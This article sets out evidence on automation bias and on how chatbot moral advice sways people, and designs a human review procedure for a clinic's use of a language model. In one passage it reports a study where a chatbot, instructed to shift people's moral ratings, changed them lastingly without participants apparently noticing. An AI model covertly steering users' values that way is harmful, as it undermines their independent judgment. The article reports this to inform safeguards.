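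The article recommends asking a friend as well, partly because people who share a moral problem often want closeness more than instruction. A friend may also know the boyfriend, or remember that the user has misjudged such a situation before. This is good advice for anyone who has such a friend, but someone who is isolated, or whose secret would be dangerous if it spread, may have only the model. That person can still ask it for the considerations on each side and how the matter looks to the friend it concerns, and can postpone anything irreversible.

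Developers could train models to refuse moral questions, but *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* warns that such a chatbot may still fail to recognise a moral problem. Many private questions do not look like moral ones. For example, a manager who asks for help with an email explaining a colleague's absence may get a polished message that reveals the colleague's illness to the whole office. The manager may not notice that this involves an ethical decision, and the model may not flag it.

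## How to organise human review of the model's output

The usual safeguard against a model's errors is to have a person check its output. This fails if reading the output changes the judgment she checks it against.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether moral advice from ChatGPT influences people's own judgments. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They then showed American participants one of these answers each and asked them to judge one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger in front of it.

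The advice shifted people's judgments in both dilemmas, and telling them that it came from a chatbot hardly reduced its influence. The follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reports that in the bridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT's advice favoured the sacrifice, compared with 25% after its advice opposed it. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the influence on people who skim may be smaller.

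In the follow-up, the figures for the bridge were 70% and 27% when ChatGPT gave an argument, and 77% and 23% when it gave only the advice. Neither study had a group without advice. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) used an earlier survey of 111 Japanese people as the group without advice. Another 1,814 people each faced one of four tasks with advice written by GPT-4. The advice shifted judgments about the switch but had no detectable effect on judgments about the bridge. With over 100 people in each group, a gap as large as the American one would have been obvious. Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, but this does not explain why Americans followed it so readily on the bridge. The influence seems real, but its size clearly varies with the case and the people.

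A chatbot's influence on people's moral judgements may last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale the immorality of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to push high ratings down and low ratings up. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later, while ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same.

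Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. They also conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade and still like the persuader. The chatbot was also set up to persuade, unlike an ordinary model asked for a list of considerations.

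### Accepting wrong output and rejecting correct output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. The manager of the sexual health clinic would make an error of commission if she knew that patients share phones but accepted a model's statement that the reminder was safe. She would make an error of omission if she did nothing about shared phones because the model had not mentioned them.

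Even experts can make these errors often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so these figures do not show how often a real product would mislead its users.

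People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9% and the public at 9.0%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have protected them from following incorrect advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. If a clinic only warns its staff against trusting the model, they could therefore ignore its correct flags as well as its incorrect ones.

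Real workplaces may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared material for specialists before they saw a patient. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. But a few doctors could still have followed a wrong assessment, even if the notes were similar on average.

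### Whether people do better with an AI system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI system (*g* = −0.23).

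The benefit of combining people and the AI system depended largely on which did the task better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was better (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference in accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
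| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell whether to trust the system or themselves. If so, the best reviewer of a model's ethical analysis is someone who could have written a good one herself. A clinic, for example, would gain little by giving the job to its most junior employee.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so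 individual figures may contain errors.

Access to a good model can also make little difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without one had a median of 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

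These studies used tasks on which researchers could measure performance. Many ethical decisions have no such measure, and the clinic would have reasons to let people decide even if the model scored better. The manager needs to know whether she will do better with the model than without it, and the averages suggest that she probably will. The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI systems did different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, but it fits an arrangement in which the model suggests considerations and people check the facts, weigh the considerations and decide.

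None of this research tested ethics review. Grohmann, who developed *EthicAlly*, observed in 2025 that there was little debate about over-reliance and unclear responsibility in research ethics, and even less empirical research. The evidence for each of the following design choices therefore comes from other work, such as medicine and the review of scientific papers.

### Writing down one's own analysis first

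The best evidence for making people think before they see a model's advice comes from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The experiment asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system recognised that ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

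| Ingredient identified correctly | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy when the system was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without thinking first, so people who thought first probably did slightly worse when the system was right. The three methods did not differ detectably, so the experiment supports thinking first in general but does not show that a written answer works better than a short wait.

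Ethics work gives two further reasons to write. Krügel and colleagues found that people are poor judges of how much advice has influenced them, so the manager cannot rely on remembering what she thought before she read the model's list. A dated note also lets the clinic see later which issues she found on her own and which of her judgments the model changed.

A large trial at ICLR, a machine learning conference, tested the same order in real work. According to Kim and colleagues, reviewers wrote their reviews of scientific papers before an automated system commented on the reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the revised versions more informative. The system could improve a review, but only after the reviewer had formed an opinion of the paper.

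The main drawback is the effort, which people dislike. In the food experiment, participants found the designs that made them think first more complex, and participants with more trust in the system tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the harder task of choosing both which ingredient to replace and the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking showed a detectable benefit. A tired manager might write only a couple of words before opening the chat. To make the step realistic, the clinic could ask her only for the issues she sees, the option she prefers and her main reason.

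### Showing considerations without a recommendation

Adding reasons to a recommendation does little to stop people from following it uncritically, since people followed ChatGPT's advice about as often when it came without an argument as when it came with one. Leaving out the recommendation removes the part they can follow without thinking.

Research on peer review suggests that a model's overall scores may have little value. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, using the same versions that the human reviewers had seen. The human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3. GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 both gave 7.9, with almost no difference between accepted and rejected papers. The models' lists of weaknesses were more useful than their scores. Across these papers and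 31 from a journal, an automated comparison found that GPT-5 had raised 46% of the human reviewers' essential concerns.

The order of a list and its omissions can still influence the reader. Users also lose out when a correct recommendation is withheld, particularly if they have little experience and nobody to ask. No experiment in ethics review has compared a list of considerations with a recommendation. The list seems better for the clinic because the manager can check each item separately.

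### Requiring a source passage for each flag

The manager can also require the model to quote the line of the draft that each flag depends on. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A quotation makes a flag easier to verify because the manager can search the draft for it. If the words are not there, she can reject the flag or ask what it was based on. Fichtl and colleagues found that models did not consistently support their criticisms with evidence from the paper they were criticising, so this check should catch some real errors.

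Unlike a quotation, an explanation from the model can be persuasive whether or not the flag is sound. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people improved more when the AI system explained its output. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and may show why these findings differ. Explanations were associated with better results when people also learned whether their answers had been right, and with worse results when they did not. People in ethics work rarely get such feedback, so explanations are probably associated with worse results for them.

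The drawback of requiring passages is that the document may not mention the most serious problem. For example, nothing in the clinic's registration form shows that patients share phones. A strict rule would make the model less likely to raise the issue, so the manager should allow it to point to a gap instead ("the form has a field for a phone number but none for whether it is safe to text"). She should also keep a separate list of missing facts. Nobody seems to have tested this rule in ethics review either.

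### Repeating the question and adding a second model

When someone does want a recommendation, they can check it with little effort by asking for it twice, in opposite wordings. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on trolley dilemmas and reports that changes to the prompt had effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. If the two answers agree, that rules out an error caused by the wording, but both could still depend on the same false assumption.

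The check takes a few minutes. It does not suit lists, because they have no yes or no to reverse. For lists, the manager can vary the starting point instead, but she will need time to read the longer combined list.

A second model can find issues that the first one missed, but it often misses the same things, and its concerns take time to check. In the peer review study, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, while human reviewers raised 11. At five minutes each, checking 36 concerns takes three hours, compared with 55 minutes for 11. If the clinic can add only one reader, a nurse who has seen neither list is probably a better choice than another model, since she knows the patients. The second model is more useful for a narrow job, such as checking that every quoted passage appears in the draft.

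### Workload and the ICML experiment

An institution can also make rules to control how people use a model. ICML tested this in 2026 by comparing a complete ban with a policy that allowed reviewers limited help from language models.

Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors accepted either policy, assigned a random 10% of them (1,686 papers) to the ban on models, and compared them with the other 15,191. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Where the conference allowed models, reviews were about 7% longer, and the people overseeing them rated them very slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference in ratings. A second comparison, with reviewers assigned at random, found no difference in review quality across 940 papers that had reviews from both groups.

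This does not show that models have no effect on reviewers, because the experiment compared rules and many people broke them. In the survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. AI-detection software classed only 48% of the reviews by those randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of the others. The software makes mistakes, but the gap suggests that the ban reduced model use without ending it. The two groups gave similar average scores but may have noticed different flaws, and nobody checked the reviews against known errors.

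The survey is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of their checking. Of the reviewers who had used a model, 84% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 76% said it had improved their review. They may have sincerely believed this, but the experiment found little or no improvement in quality.

A clinic that wants reviewers to write their own analysis first has to give them time for it, since many reviewers blamed their workload for breaking the rules. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studied automation bias in pathology, notes that research disagrees about whether time pressure makes this bias worse. The main reason to limit workload is therefore that busy people skip steps. Limiting the number of cases each person reviews is safer than limiting the flags per case, because a cap on flags could remove the rare serious one. With fewer cases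 per person, review will take longer or the clinic will need more staff.

### Naming who decides and recording why

If several people see a model's output, each may assume that another has checked it. The clinic should name one person to make the decision, with the power to reject the output. For this to work, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the person must know that they may override the system, must have practised on cases where its output was wrong, and must be able to override it without harming their career. The book also cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, because knowing that their moral advice came from a chatbot did little to help people.

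The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors, which gives some support for making a named person responsible for the review. But a named reviewer who has no time to read the file only takes the blame for errors, so the role has to include time for the review.

That person also needs a record of why colleagues accepted or rejected each flag. Staff should have to give reasons for both decisions. If they have to explain only rejections, accepting becomes the easier option and automation bias gets worse. If they have to explain only acceptances, they will dismiss too many flags. Each reason should include a fact that somebody else can check, such as "receiving a text is free here", because "not relevant" on its own is useless a year later.

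The record should include the model's name and version, the date, the prompt and the actual output. Grohmann warns that the same proposal can produce different reports on different occasions, so nobody can count on recreating the output after a complaint. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar record for peer review, a short form on which reviewers describe how they used a model. Filling in a form takes a few minutes per case, and people may learn to do it without thinking, so the form should be short and someone should occasionally read the completed forms.

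### Measuring what everyone missed

Accepted and rejected flags do not show what the model and its reviewers overlooked. Complaints reveal some of it, but late and incompletely. One way to check for missed problems is to plant one in a document and see who finds it. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, so it is not safe to assume that human readers would have caught whatever the model missed.

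Two independent lists allow a rough estimate without planting anything. Suppose that over a year the manager finds 12 real issues on her own and the nurse finds ten, with eight in common. The nurse found eight of the manager's 12, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all issues, her ten imply a total of

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The nurse and the manager together found 14 issues, so they probably missed about one. This estimate assumes that the nurse is as likely to find an issue the manager missed as one the manager found. In practice both will notice the obvious issues and overlook the subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher. If the nurse reads the manager's list first, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes meaningless.

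*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a more direct measure of automation bias: the number of cases where someone's first judgment was right and a wrong output led them to change it. The clinic can also count the cases where the model corrected a wrong first judgment. Both counts require a written first judgment and facts that later settle who was right, so they exclude disagreements such as how much weight privacy deserves.

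Measuring misses takes staff time, and a small clinic will see too few cases for precise figures, especially about rare problems. The measurements still give people some of the feedback they otherwise lack.

### A complete procedure for the clinic

The clinic uses the full procedure for any new message, form or letter that could reveal that someone is a patient. A change to the opening hours on a poster does not need it. Staff take questions about an identifiable patient to a colleague or an ethics committee and never enter them into the model. The steps for the appointment reminder are as follows.

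| Step | Who | What they read | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | The draft and the registration form | The issues she sees, the option she prefers and her main reason |
| 2 | Nurse | The same documents, but not the manager's notes | Her own list of issues |
| 3 | Manager | The model's considerations and missing facts, with a passage or gap for each | The output, prompt, model version and date |
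| 4 | Receptionist | The questions about missing facts | Answers, and how she knows |
| 5 | Manager and nurse | All three lists and the receptionist's answers | Whether they accept each issue, and why |
| 6 | Clinic's lead | The draft, the merged list and the reasons | The decision, in the lead's own words |
| 7 | Manager, three months later | Complaints, missed appointments and staff comments | Any issue that nobody raised, and any judgment that proved wrong |

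The manager uses her usual issue-spotting prompt and also asks the model to give a passage or gap with each item. The nurse works before step 3 so that nobody can tell her what the model found. At step 5, part of the record might look like this.

| Issue | Raised by | Passage or gap | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner could cancel the appointment | Model | "Reply CANCEL" | Accepted: the receptionist confirms that the system cancels without a call |
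| The number may not be private | Manager, nurse, model | The form does not ask whether it is safe to text | Accepted: couples often fill in the form together |
| Patients pay to receive the message | Model | None | Rejected: receiving a text is free here |

The lead decides to leave out the clinic's name, to text only patients who have told a nurse in private that their number is safe, and to accept cancellations only by phone. She writes that this protects patients with violent partners, that some patients may mistake a text that doesn't name the clinic for a scam, and that she will reconsider if missed appointments rise. If she wants to test the decision, she can then ask the model for a recommendation in both wordings. If the answers contradict each other, she records them but does not let them affect her decision. If they match each other but differ from her decision, she looks for a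 fact or reason she has missed. If a patient later complains, the lead answers with her own reasons.

Twice a year, a colleague from another clinic prepares two old drafts with known problems. The manager and the nurse review one without the model and one with it. The results are too few to prove much on their own, but they may show that someone who used to spot shared phones without the model no longer checks for them.

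The lead can withdraw the tool, and she writes down the grounds before anyone starts using it, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards. She stops its use immediately if someone enters a patient's details or if staff dismissed a real danger because the model had called it harmless. When the supplier changes the model, she suspends it until the manager has rerun five old cases and compared the results. At the end of each year she withdraws it if any of these is true:

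- the model changed more right judgments into wrong ones than wrong into right
- no issue that only the model raised led to a change in a message or form
- staff wrote their own lists after reading the output in more than one case in ten
- the manager or the nurse now misses so much unaided that the model no longer makes up for it

The third problem may be the clinic's fault, since people who have no time for step 1 will skip it whatever tool they use. If so, the lead should reduce their workload before she tries the model again. While the model is out of use, the manager, nurse and receptionist carry on with every step except step 3.
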